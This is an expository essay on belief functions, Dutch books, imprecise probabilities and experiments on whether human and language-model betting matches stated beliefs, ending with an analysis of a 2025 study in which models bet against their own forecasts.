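Smets and Kennes devised another murder case in which the two views lead to different bets. A crime boss chooses one of three people, Peter, Paul and Mary, to kill Mr Jones. He throws a die to decide the killer's sex, with an even number for a woman and an odd number for a man. A judge knows this, but not how the die fell or how the boss would choose between the two men. The judge puts a mass of 0.5 on Mary and 0.5 on the pair {Peter, Paul}. Splitting the second mass equally gives betting probabilities of 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 for each man.

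The judge then learns that Peter, if the boss didn't choose him, would certainly have gone to the police station to get an alibi, and that he did go. Peter is therefore innocent. Under Smets's rule, the mass on the pair moves to Paul, and the judge now bets on Mary and Paul at 1/2 each. A Bayesian with the same initial betting probabilities would remove Peter and rescale the others, which gives Mary

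(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Smets and Kennes objected that this answer depends on Paul's 1/4, which nothing in the evidence supports. If x is the initial probability that Paul is the killer, the Bayesian answer is 0.5/(0.5 + x), and x could be anything from 0 to 0.5. They compared the die to a pack of cards in which red means Mary and black means a man. No black card has Paul's name on it, so it makes no sense to ask how many of them would have selected him. They preferred 1/2 but granted that choosing between the two answers was a matter of opinion.

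Their formula can also be used to argue against them. As x goes from 0 to 0.5, Mary's probability falls from 1 to 1/2, so Smets's answer is correct for a boss who always picks Paul over Peter and too low for any other. Suppose the boss orders 200 such murders and tosses a coin to choose between the men. Mary commits about 100 of them, and Peter and Paul about 50 each. Someone who sold a £1 ticket on Mary for £0.50 every time Peter turned out to be innocent would collect about £75 and pay out about £100. If the boss always picked Paul over Peter, the seller would break even on average, and no other habit would let the seller make a profit. Smets and Kennes could reply that the boss's choice may not follow any habit or random process. But a judge who can't rule out a habit has a good reason to ask for more than £0.50.

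### A sure loss across time

The judge's odds before and after the alibi also conflict. Smets and Kennes distinguished between learning that Peter is innocent and making a bet that is void if he is guilty. They thought a judge who made such a bet before hearing the alibi should price Mary at 2/3, as a Bayesian would, but at 1/2 after hearing it. They cited Ramsey, who had noted that the odds for a conditional bet can differ from what a person would believe after learning that the condition holds.

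Suppose we change the story so that the judge knows from the start that they will find out whether Peter went to the police station. An opponent who knows how the judge revises beliefs can then propose three trades, all at the judge's own prices:

1. Before the news, the judge pays £16 for a ticket that returns £24 if Mary is guilty. If Peter is guilty, the opponent refunds the £16.
2. Also before the news, the judge receives £1 for promising to pay £4 if Peter is guilty.
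3. If the news shows that Peter is innocent, the judge receives £12 for promising to pay £24 if Mary is guilty.

| Killer | First trade | Second trade | Third trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | £0 | −£3 | none | −£3 |
| Paul | −£16 | +£1 | +£12 | −£3 |
| Mary | +£8 | +£1 | −£12 | −£3 |

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1993) describes the general result that a bettor can construct a book like this against any updating rule except Bayes's. He stresses that coherence over time is a property of a strategy for revising beliefs, not of two opinions held on different days. A judge who simply changed their mind would be safe, because the opponent wouldn't know in advance which way to trade.

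Paul Snow argued in *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books* (1998) that Smets's transferable belief model (TBM) exposes an agent to Dutch books by separating betting from believing. Zhou and Feng endorse this conclusion in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*. Smets had already denied it in 1993, in a paper whose title begins *No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM*.

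Smets and Kennes gave a version of the defence a year later. Their agent, like the guard with the two alarms, knows nothing about two questions, one with possible answers A1 and A2 and the other with B1, B2 and B3. It pays $0.45 for a ticket that returns $1 if A1 is true, which it values at $0.50, and $0.60 for one that returns $1 if B1 is false, which it values at about $0.67. Then it learns that A1 and B1 are equivalent. Exactly one ticket will win, so it has paid $1.05 for $1. Smets and Kennes again appealed to the shared frame, arguing that an agent who knew about the equivalence would use one frame for both bets and reject one of them.

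This reply works if the bets are offered together. An agent that didn't know about the equivalence thought that both tickets might win, and a Bayesian with the same prices would have bought them too. But suppose the agent knows about the equivalence throughout, and someone offers it bets on only A1 and A2 on Monday, then separate bets on B1, B2 and B3 on Tuesday. The frame has two alternatives on Monday and three on Tuesday, so the agent buys A1 for $0.45, then B2 and B3 for $0.30 each, and is certain to lose $0.05. To avoid the loss, it would need to know on Monday which bets it will be offered on Tuesday.

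Smets and Kennes had a separate answer to Dutch books that rely on new evidence. They argued that an agent who knows a fact knows it for every bet, so no opponent can combine bets that treat the fact as known with bets that treat it as unknown. That is true of bets made at the same time, but in the £3 book the judge learns about Peter only after the first two trades, and those earlier tickets still count. A judge who foresaw all three trades could refuse to start, but would then no longer be valuing each ticket at its pignistic price.

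The objection questionably assumes that a sure loss from bets made at different times reveals a fault in the judge's beliefs. David Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a bookie can also guarantee a profit by betting with both members of a married couple who disagree, though neither need be irrational. Perhaps a person's opinions today and tomorrow need not agree either. The comparison only partly helps Smets, because the judge's disagreement with their later self is predictable and comes from a rule they chose to follow.

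Zhou and Feng's remedy gives the agent a prior probability for each possibility and uses these priors when converting masses into betting probabilities. The betting probabilities then need not depend on the frame, and they fit with their rules for learning new facts. But the agent needs probabilities before it has any evidence, which Smets wanted to avoid.

### Buying and selling prices

Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) kept the connection between belief and betting but gave up the single price. An agent has a highest price at which it will buy a ticket and a lowest price at which it will sell one, which Walley called the lower and upper probabilities of the claim. If the listener in the first murder case uses the support and the plausibility as these prices, they will buy a ticket on a male killer for up to £0.70 and sell one for no less than £1. For a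 female killer, the prices are £0 and £0.30. An opponent must now pay £1.30 for both tickets, so the earlier Dutch book no longer works. At any price between £0.70 and £1, the listener can decline to trade on a male killer, whereas Smets's listener would buy below £0.85 and sell above it.

The two theories are less alike than they look, because they give different results when the agent learns something. In the case of Peter, Paul and Mary, Walley's judge starts with every probability function that gives Mary 1/2, removes Peter from each and rescales. Mary's probability is then anywhere from 1/2 to 1, depending on how the boss chooses between the men. The judge will buy a ticket on Mary for up to £0.50 but won't sell one for less than £1, and so refuses the third trade in the £3 book. For Smets's judge, Peter's alibi leaves a mass of 0.5 on Mary, 0.5 on Paul and nothing on the pair. Mary's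 support, plausibility and betting probability are all 1/2, and the judge's ignorance about the boss no longer affects any of them.

Someone who rejects Smets's two levels can still use his mathematics by interpreting belief functions directly through bets. *Coherence in the aggregate* (2015) develops a betting method of this kind, which gives belief functions their own test of coherence.

### The plausibility transformation

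Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, kept both belief functions and a single probability for each possibility, but changed the rule that connects them. Their plausibility transformation is the rule that failed Smets's test with the two friends and the drinks:

P(x) = pl(x) / Σ pl(y), summed over every possibility y.

Peter, Paul and Mary each have a plausibility of 0.5 before the alibi, so each gets a probability of 1/3. After the alibi rules out Peter, Mary and Paul get 1/2 each. Removing Peter from the initial probabilities and rescaling also gives 1/2 each. In general, converting the masses to probabilities and then updating by Bayes's rule gives the same result as updating the masses and then converting them, so an opponent can't exploit a difference between the two results.

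| Method | Mary before | Paul before | Mary after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic, revising the masses | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pignistic, revising the probabilities | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Plausibility transformation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Walley's buying and selling prices | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 1 |

The weak point is Mary's initial 1/3, because the die gave her a known chance of 1/2. Anyone who sold £1 tickets on her at that price would collect about £33 for every £50 they paid out. Cobb and Shenoy answered that the pignistic probabilities have a similar problem, since a boss who always prefers Peter to Paul would ruin someone who bet on Mary against Peter at 2 to 1. The first problem is more serious, because an opponent could exploit a bettor who gives Mary 1/3 using only the die, which the bettor also knows about, whereas exploiting the pignistic bettor requires knowing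 something about the boss that the bettor doesn't.

The plausibility transformation can give a claim a probability far below its support. Smets gave an example with 70 possibilities. The first has a mass of 0.30, the second has 0.01, and the other 0.69 is on the set of all possibilities except the first. The pignistic probability of the first is 0.30. Under the plausibility transformation it is less than 0.01, because each of the other 69 has a plausibility of at least 0.69. Cobb and Shenoy defended this result by imagining hundreds of independent pieces of evidence exactly like this one. Combining them would put almost all the mass on the second possibility. Their argument is a reason to prefer the plausibility transformation when an agent is storing evidence to combine with more evidence later, but not when it is placing a single bet now.

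Cobb and Shenoy's other main example shows why it matters whether evidence is stored as masses or as pignistic probabilities. Thirty sensors report whether a target is a friend or a foe. Eleven good sensors work 99% of the time, and 19 poorer ones work 90% of the time. Ten good sensors and one poor one indicate a friend, while one good sensor and 18 poor ones indicate a foe. Combining the masses makes a friend about ten times as likely as a foe. Converting each sensor's masses into pignistic probabilities before combining them by Bayes's rule makes a foe about 11 times as likely as a friend. The results differ because the conversion assumes that a broken sensor is equally likely to show either reading, which is not part of the evidence.

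Smets's agent avoids this by converting its masses into probabilities only when it has to decide. Cobb and Shenoy objected that decisions happen in the middle of reasoning and can affect what the agent learns next. But an agent could keep its masses after each decision and continue reasoning from them, so the sensor example is an objection to Smets only if the agent discards its masses. The £3 book is a stronger objection because the judge loses even after keeping the masses.

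### Elga's two bets

Walley's agents can refuse both to buy and to sell, and Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that this freedom permits irrational choices. Suppose an agent knows it will be offered two bets on the same claim, one right after the other. The first bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both would be foolish.

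An agent with a single probability and no aversion to risk won't make the mistake of refusing both bets. The first bet is worth taking if the probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But if the agent's probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is worth taking under some of them and not under others. The usual rules for such agents allow it to refuse the first bet and then the second.

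A natural repair is to forbid the agent from refusing the second bet after refusing the first. Elga objected that the first refusal doesn't change what the second bet could win or lose, so it shouldn't affect whether the agent may refuse. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions were too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make a reasonable series of decisions. If the agent knows that both bets are coming, it can compare whole plans, see that taking both is better than refusing both whatever the truth, and avoid refusing both. This works only if the agent expects the second offer and sticks to its plan. Still, Elga's agent is only permitted to refuse both bets, whereas Smets's judge must accept all three trades in the £3 book if they follow their prices.

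Smets's agent has a single probability for each decision, so it takes at least one of Elga's bets if the frame stays the same. If the frame changes between offers, it can refuse both. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the claim, and the first offer comes with separate bets on three ways the claim could be true. The claim's betting probability is then 3/4, and the agent refuses the first bet. If the second offer comes with separate bets on three ways the claim could be false, the probability is 1/4, and the agent refuses the second bet too.

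### Reasons from outside Smets's theory

Some philosophers who have no interest in belief functions also deny that betting odds are degrees of belief. In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb discuss the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. Suppose they offer her a ticket at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. If she always buys, she will have one winning ticket after heads or two losing ones after tails. At £0.50 a ticket, she would gain £0.50 or lose £1, so she would lose money on average. She breaks even on average at a third of a pound a ticket, when she would gain or lose about £0.67.

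Christopher Hitchcock used betting odds to argue that in the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty's degree of belief in heads should be 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb replied that the odds can't settle the question, because the amount she bets depends on how the coin landed. This can also happen in bets that don't involve memory loss. Someone who is 50% sure of heads should refuse an even bet on heads if the rules double the stake whenever the coin lands tails. An observer who didn't know about the doubling would wrongly infer from the refusal that the person was less than 50% sure.

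In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences. The monk may think that rain is likely, but he doesn't care whether it rains or whether he wins money, so no bet attracts him. If degrees of belief are dispositions to bet, he doesn't have any. A follower of Ramsey could say that the monk's degree of belief is whatever odds he would accept if he wanted to win. But a monk who wanted to win would be psychologically very different, and his opinions might be different too. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that a theory of rational belief should treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than define it by bets or preferences.

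None of this is evidence for belief functions. Eriksson and Hájek held that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, and the person who refuses the doubled bet has an ordinary probability of 0.5 for heads. Someone can agree with Smets that beliefs are not bets without adopting masses or the pignistic formula.

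## Why choices can differ from beliefs: risk, ambiguity and experiments with people

Eriksson and Hájek's monk turns down every bet because he doesn't want the winnings. Most people want them, but some want them more than others, so a choice depends on both what a person believes and how they value the possible results. An observer who sees only the choice can't work out the belief without also knowing those values.

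### A refusal with two explanations

An agent that has 100 units of money, values wealth by its logarithm, and believes a claim to degree 0.7 will refuse a bet that gains 40 units if the claim is true and loses 60 if it is false. A risk-neutral agent would break even on this bet at a belief of 60/(40 + 60) = 0.6, so an observer who assumes that the agent is risk-neutral will conclude that its belief is at most 0.6.

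Like the person who turned down the £0.40 rain ticket, the agent is right to refuse. Its threshold in utility is

[ln(100) − ln(40)] / [ln(140) − ln(40)] ≈ 0.73,

and a belief of 0.7 falls just short of it. If the same agent owned 1,000 units, the threshold would be about 0.61 and it would accept, with no change in what it believed.

Smaller stakes reduce the distortion. If the agent with 100 units could gain 0.4 or lose 0.6, its threshold would be about 0.601. But people have little reason to think hard about trivial sums, so an experimenter who shrinks the stakes to limit the effect of risk aversion may get careless answers.

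### Matching a belief to a known chance

A better remedy is to let the agent choose between two ways of winning the same prize. One option pays if the event happens, and the other pays if someone draws a red ball from a box in which a known proportion x of the balls are red. The experimenter varies x until the agent switches options. Heath and Tversky (1991) trace this idea to Ramsey in *Preference and Belief*.

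Let p be the agent's belief in the event, u₁ its utility if it wins the prize, and u₀ its utility if it doesn't. The two options are worth

pu₁ + (1 − p)u₀ and xu₁ + (1 − x)u₀.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(p − x)(u₁ − u₀).

The second bracket is positive for anyone who wants the prize. As x rises, the agent therefore switches from the event to the box at x = p. The curvature of its utility changes the size of u₁ − u₀ but not its sign. With a prize of 40 units, the agent in the example would choose the event over a 65% chance but would choose a 75% chance over the event, so its belief lies between 65% and 75%.

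An experimenter can also ask for the switching point directly and then draw x at random. If x is above the stated point, the agent gets the known chance, and otherwise it gets the bet on the event. The agent then does best by stating its true switching point. If it believed the event to degree 0.7 but said 0.8, it would gain nothing on most draws, and on a draw of 0.75 it would get the bet on the event instead of the better known chance.

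For an agent that follows Smets's theory, the switching point is the pignistic probability. The listener in the first murder case has support of 0.7 for a male killer but would switch at 0.85. The method removes the effect of risk aversion on the betting probability but does not reveal the credal level behind it.

### Ellsberg's urns

The derivation assumes that a person who believes an event to degree 0.5 treats it the same as a known chance of 0.5. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that break this assumption. One box contains 50 red and 50 green balls, and a second contains 100 red and green balls in unknown proportion. You pick a box, guess a colour, draw a ball, and win $20 if the guess is right. Many people have no preference between the colours but would rather bet on the first box, and many later experiments confirmed this.

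Someone who prefers the first box whichever colour they bet on seems to give red and green each a probability below 0.5 in the second box. If they switched at a known chance of 0.4 for each colour, the matching method would return two beliefs that add up to 0.8, although one of the colours is certain to come up. These figures look more like Walley's buying prices than probabilities. They don't fit Smets's rule either, because his agent would bet on each colour at 0.5 and have no reason to prefer either box.

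Ellsberg's other urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, because a yellow ball wins either of the second pair of bets. All four bets pay the same prize, so no utility function for money can explain the pattern. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly, though he considered the behaviour "deliberate and orderly".

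Theorists disagree about whether this preference is also rational. Howard Raiffa pointed out that a person facing the unknown box can toss a fair coin to choose a colour, and will then win half the time whatever the box contains. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to pay extra for the known box. Ellsberg continued to defend the preference as reasonable.

Ambiguity aversion also depends on whether people can compare the options. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found it when people evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, but it seemed to disappear when each person saw only one of the two. The matching method relies on comparing an uncertain event with a known chance, so it may bring out ambiguity aversion even as it removes the distortion caused by risk aversion.

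### Betting on one's own knowledge

Ellsberg's urns are games of chance. Heath and Tversky tested whether people also avoid ambiguity when they bet on their own knowledge. In their first experiment, participants answered 30 four-choice questions on topics such as history and sports, and rated their confidence in each answer from 25%, a pure guess, to 100%. For half of the questions, they could then bet either on their answer or on a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. Someone who was 75% sure could bet on being right or on drawing one of 75 winning chips from a bag of 100.

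Subjects tended to bet on their own answer when their confidence was above about 65%, and on a lottery with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence when it was lower. If they had acted on their stated confidence, they would have had no reason to prefer either bet, and if they had disliked ambiguity, they would always have chosen the lottery. The 26 subjects who played for money and the 29 who didn't showed the same pattern, which was slightly stronger in the unpaid group. Both groups were overconfident. The paid subjects were 60% confident on average and right 47% of the time, so the lotteries offered better odds overall than their answers did.

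Heath and Tversky explained the pattern with their competence hypothesis, that people prefer to bet where they feel knowledgeable. The outcome of a bet can bring pride or embarrassment as well as a gain or loss of money. Someone who knows football can take credit for a correct prediction and blame a wrong one on an upset, while someone who knows nothing about it gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant after a bad one.

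Errors in the stated figures could also explain some of Heath and Tversky's results, but not all of them. Subjects who were really 85% sure but wrote down 75% were right to prefer their own answers to a 75% lottery. However, some of the evidence involved no stated confidence. Heath and Tversky offered 184 people a choice between two bets on a randomly chosen share. They could win $5 by correctly guessing whether it would rise or fall the next day, or whether it had risen or fallen the day before. Two thirds preferred to guess about the next day, although they knew no more about it. Heath and Tversky suggested that people feel more ignorant about a fact that others could already know.

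### What the matching method leaves in

The value of money can depend on the event, as the value of pride in a correct answer does. Suppose an employee believes to degree 0.7 that their company will do well. They would be much richer if it did, so a money prize would be worth 1 to them in that case and 2 if the company did badly. A bet on the company is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A known chance x of the same prize is worth x(0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) = 1.3x, since it could pay out in either case. The employee switches from the bet to the known chance when x passes 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, so an observer who took the switching point for the belief would be 16 percentage points too low. More choices of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because an employee who believed to degree 0.54 that the company would do well, and valued the prize equally in both cases, would make the same ones.

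A second problem is hedging. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli (2024) used a game in which each player picks one of four boxes and wins €7 if a person from an earlier experiment picked a different one. They also paid players for accurate beliefs about which box that person had picked. If both payments came from the same round, a cautious player who chose box A could exaggerate the probability that the other person had also chosen A, to collect more for the belief if the choice lost. Wolff and Folli prevented this by paying for the choice in one round and the belief in another.

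Incentives can also be too weak to matter. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) paid players up to 10 cents a round for accurate predictions, with a deduction that grew with the square of the error. Reporting a probability 0.1 away from one's real belief cost a tenth of a cent on average. Nyarko and Schotter kept these payments small so that players wouldn't give up earnings in the game to earn more from their predictions.

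### Stated beliefs and play in games

Economists have tested whether people act on their stated beliefs by having them play games and say what they expect the other player to do. A choice fits the stated belief if it is a best response, meaning that it has the highest expected payoff given that belief. This definition assumes that people are risk-neutral, so it counts some cautious choices as inconsistent.

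In Nyarko and Schotter's main experiment, 28 students played a game with two options, Green and Red, 60 times against the same opponent. Before each round, they wrote down the probability that the opponent would choose each colour. The first player earned 6 points for choosing Green against Green and 3 for Green against Red, or 3 points for choosing Red against Green and 5 for Red against Red, so Green was the better choice if the probability of facing Green was above 0.4. The students' choices fitted their stated beliefs in 1,272 of 1,680 cases, or about 76%. Random choices would have fitted half the time. Beliefs calculated from the opponent's past moves fitted about 55% of the choices.

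The students' stated beliefs were no more accurate than the average of their opponent's past moves. Reporting that average would have earned them slightly more under the scoring rule ($4.43 instead of $4.26). Nyarko and Schotter also considered that players might have first chosen a move by some other method and then reported a belief that justified it. The stated beliefs would then fit the choices well without having caused them.

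*Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs* studied a different repeated game and found that beliefs estimated from an opponent's past moves could predict choices better than stated beliefs did. It also found that paying people to state their beliefs changed how some of them played in the early rounds, while asking without payment did not.

Consistency was much lower when people played each game only once. In *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker (2008) gave subjects 14 games with three options for each player. On average, subjects did not choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker concluded that people saw a game differently when stating beliefs and when playing, and that their beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices. In an earlier draft, they also wrote that subjects seemed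 to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs. If so, people may work out something when reporting a belief that they don't use when choosing.

Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, ran ten games of the same size and got a better result, with 67.2% of choices fitting the stated beliefs. The working paper, Rey-Biel's *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (2005), reports 73% for 80 students and suggests three reasons for the difference. First, the two players' payoffs always added up to £12, so no choice could increase their combined payoff. Second, the payoffs were small whole numbers of pounds. Third, subjects stated how many of ten people would choose each option instead of giving probabilities. Asking for beliefs before or after the choices made no difference.

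Two of the ten games had far lower rates, 47.5% and 55%. In both, one player had an option that paid the same whatever the other did. In one game, a player could take a certain £5 or choose an option that paid £8, £5 or £1, depending on the opponent's choice. Someone who gave these payoffs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would expect £5.70 from the second option, so taking the £5 would count as inconsistent. But a player who valued the winnings by their logarithm would be right to take the £5.

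However, risk aversion probably isn't the main cause of inconsistency. Colman, Kölle and colleagues (2019) took subjects through structured deliberation before they chose, but only just over half of the choices were best responses. Allowing for risk aversion made little systematic difference, and allowing for how much players cared about each other's payoffs raised the rate only slightly. Many of the inconsistent choices also cost little. Rey-Biel's students lost an average of about 30 pence a game by departing from their stated beliefs, while the worst possible choices would have cost them about £3.

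### Why the studies differ

In seven earlier studies that Wolff and Folli list, between 52% and 89% of choices fitted the stated beliefs. The results differ partly because the number of options differed, and a guess is more likely to fit the beliefs when there are fewer options. The last column below therefore rescales each result so that 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect consistency.

| Study | Options | Choices that fit | Guessing | Distance from guessing |
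|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75.7% | 50% | 51% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker | 3 | 52% | 33.3% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67.2% | 33.3% | 51% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68.4% | 25% | 58% |

After this adjustment, Nyarko and Schotter's students were no more consistent than Rey-Biel's, and the players who had to choose among four boxes were the most consistent. Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker's subjects were still much less consistent, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.

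Wolff and Folli proposed that people are less consistent when they are less sure of their own beliefs. In their model, a person has a range of possible probabilities and draws one from it each time they need a belief. Someone asked about a coin toss will say 50% every time, but asked about a football match, they might say 60% now and 33% on the way home without having learned anything new. If the person draws once for the choice and again for the report, the two can disagree even though both come from the same range.

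With two options, let ε be the chance that a draw favours the option that the person's average belief does not. The choice and the report agree if neither draw does this or if both do, so the rate of agreement is

(1 − ε)² + ε².

If one draw in five goes the wrong way, the rate is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%.

Wolff and Folli first tried to make people more certain by showing them up to 360 earlier choices of boxes. Among 55 players, this had no overall effect on consistency. They then devised the model, which predicts that information should help people whose expectations it confirms and unsettle those whose expectations it contradicts. The data fitted this pattern, but they built the model to explain a surprising result, so it needs testing on new data.

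In each of the new test's six rounds, 58 people stated their beliefs, waited seven seconds and stated them again. They rated the same box least likely both times in only 199 of 348 cases (57%), so the two reports matched less often than choices and reports had in the main experiment. Some people may have changed their answer because the experimenters said they were interested in whether estimates change over time. But that wouldn't explain why people whose choice had fitted their first report were more likely to repeat that report, as the model predicts.

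A third experiment asked players how certain they were of the probabilities they had given. Players who were more certain than usual were more consistent, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of certainty. Players were also more consistent when a mistake mattered more. When the gap between the two least likely boxes was ten points wider, a consistent choice was about 12 points more likely. Some of the inconsistency was probably due to misunderstanding. Wolff and Folli had to exclude 30 of the 110 people they recruited, who picked the box they had called the most likely, the worst choice available, in at least half of the rounds.

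### What carries over to language models

The matching method is useful for language models because nobody knows how a model values points. Some statistical tests assume no utility function at all. But a model might prefer known odds to vague ones, or prefer to back its own answers, because it learned from text by people who do. An experimenter can check for a preference for known odds by offering the uncertain bet alone in some runs and beside a known chance in others, as Fox and Tversky did with people.

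The prize is also fictional. It is slightly reassuring that Heath and Tversky's unpaid subjects behaved much like the paid ones, but those subjects knew what it is like to win money and to be wrong in front of someone. If a model ignores the points, its choices imply no probability, even if they switch neatly at some value of x.

Models have a large advantage over human subjects because an experimenter can ask them again in a fresh context, with no memory of the first answer. If the report and the choice come from separate runs, the model can't adjust its report to justify its choice or hedge one payment against the other. However, the two prompts then differ, and Kim and Kang's results show how much the text before an answer can change a model's measured confidence.

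Running a model in fresh contexts also shows how much its reports vary. Suppose its stated confidence is above a bet's threshold in 90% of runs and below it in 10%. Reports from two separate runs will then fall on the same side of the threshold 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). If the model's choices also agree with its reports 82% of the time, the 18% disagreement is no evidence that it acts on a different belief from the one it states.

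## Experiments in which language models place bets

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models for probabilities and, in separate prompts, offered them bets on the same questions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They often bet against the probabilities they had given.

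Pal and colleagues chose 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Each question had opened after the models' training data ended and had at least 100 forecasters. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers got a stated confidence by having the model analyse the question and give a probability. They got a token-probability confidence by having it answer only "T" or "F" and comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two letters.

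In a separate prompt, the model then received $100 and a market price for each side (0.454 for Yes on the revenue question). It had to choose a side and a stake. The goal in some prompts was to maximise its expected money, and in others to maximise the expected logarithm of its money.

### The best stake

Suppose a ticket on Yes costs m and pays 1. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of its capital ends up with 1 − f + f/m times that capital if the answer is Yes, and 1 − f times if it is No. If it believes Yes to degree p, the expected multiple is

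1 + f(p − m)/m.

A bettor with linear utility should stake everything on Yes if p is above m and everything on No if p is below m, however small the difference.

A bettor with logarithmic utility maximises

p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest where an extra penny staked would add as much expected utility through a win as it would take away through a loss:

p(1 − m) / (m + f(1 − m)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f).

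Solving for f gives the best stake,

f = (p − m) / (1 − m).

If p is below m, the bettor should instead stake (m − p)/m on No. This rule is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956.

Pal and colleagues first checked whether the models could apply these rules to a fair coin, with a price of 0.25 for heads. Since p is 0.5, a linear bettor should stake all $100 on heads, which returns $400 or nothing. A logarithmic bettor should stake a third of its money (0.25/0.75), which leaves it with $200 after heads and about $67 after tails. Most of the models could bet correctly in artificial cases like this one, so their later mistakes probably weren't due to arithmetic alone. The coin prompt also included a worked example with an error. For a bettor whose probability of Yes was 0.15 when the price was 0.25, it gave the best stake on No as $13.30, but the formula gives $40.

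An observer learns more from the logarithmic version, because they can calculate a probability from the stake. Rearranging the formula gives p = m + f(1 − m), so a $20 stake on Yes in the revenue question implies a belief of 0.454 + 0.2 × 0.546, or about 0.56. With linear utility, the bet shows only whether the belief is above or below the price.

### Bets on the wrong side

Pal and colleagues measured how far each bet was from the best bet given the model's earlier confidence. They compared the average distance with that of two simple strategies, never betting (and so keeping the $100) and betting as though every event had a probability of 0.5. When the prompt asked for logarithmic utility, most models had a larger average distance than either strategy, whether the researchers used stated confidence or token probabilities.

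Poor bet sizing could explain some of this. A model whose degree of belief in the revenue claim was 0.554 should stake about $18 on Yes. A $50 stake on Yes would be $32 away from the best bet, farther than staking nothing, which would be $18 away. Pal and colleagues therefore also counted how often the models chose the right side regardless of stake, backing Yes when their confidence was above the price and No when it was below.

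No model chose the right side more than 79% of the time under any combination of confidence measure and utility function. That best result is similar to the 76% that Nyarko and Schotter found for students choosing between two options. Several models did much worse, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence more than half the time.

### What the price can and can't explain

The models saw the market price only when they bet. A price based on many people's forecasts is evidence, so a sensible bettor might change its mind after seeing it. Suppose a model moves a share w of the way from its own probability to the price. Its new probability is

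p′ = (1 − w)p + wm,

and the difference from the price becomes

p′ − m = (1 − w)(p − m).

This has the same sign as before as long as w is less than 1. If a model's stated probability of 0.60 moved halfway towards 0.454, it would become 0.527. The best stake would fall from about $27 to $13 but should still be on Yes. Partial deference to the market can therefore explain stakes that are too small, but not bets on the wrong side.

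A model that deferred completely to the price, adopting it as its own probability, would have no reason to prefer either side. Because the prompt required a bet, the model would have to choose arbitrarily. If it had no tendency to favour Yes or No, its bets would match its earlier confidence about half the time.

The betting prompt also instructed the model to form its own estimate before comparing it with the price. This estimate could differ from the model's earlier one, especially if the earlier one came from a single letter and the new one followed some reasoning. The bet might then be a good one given the new estimate but not the earlier one. Comparing the bet with both estimates would show whether the model had changed its estimate or had failed to act on it.

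Smets's theory also allows some reversals. Suppose a model has support of 0.40 for Yes and 0.30 for No, with the other 0.30 left open. Its betting probability for Yes is 0.55. If it reported its support, it would say 0.40 and then correctly back Yes at a price of 0.454. But it could never report support above the price and correctly back No, because the betting probability is at least as high as the support when no mass is on the empty set. Reading the reported figures as support is also strained, because Pal and colleagues asked for a probability and their token measure forces the figures for T and F to add up to 1.

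### Noise, examples and old models

Random variation is a weak explanation for the worst results. Pal and colleagues report a correlation of around 85–90% between the sides a model chose under the two utility functions. If this means the sides matched about 87.5% of the time, the formula from Wolff and Folli's model of human inconsistency implies that the model bet against the side it usually favoured about 7% of the time. A correlation coefficient of that size would usually imply even fewer such bets.

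For bets to match confidence only 79% of the time, the confidence reports would also have to fall on the wrong side of the price about 17% of the time. That is plausible if many of them were close to the price. However, noise that favours neither side can't reduce the match rate below 50%, so something more systematic must have affected the GPT models.

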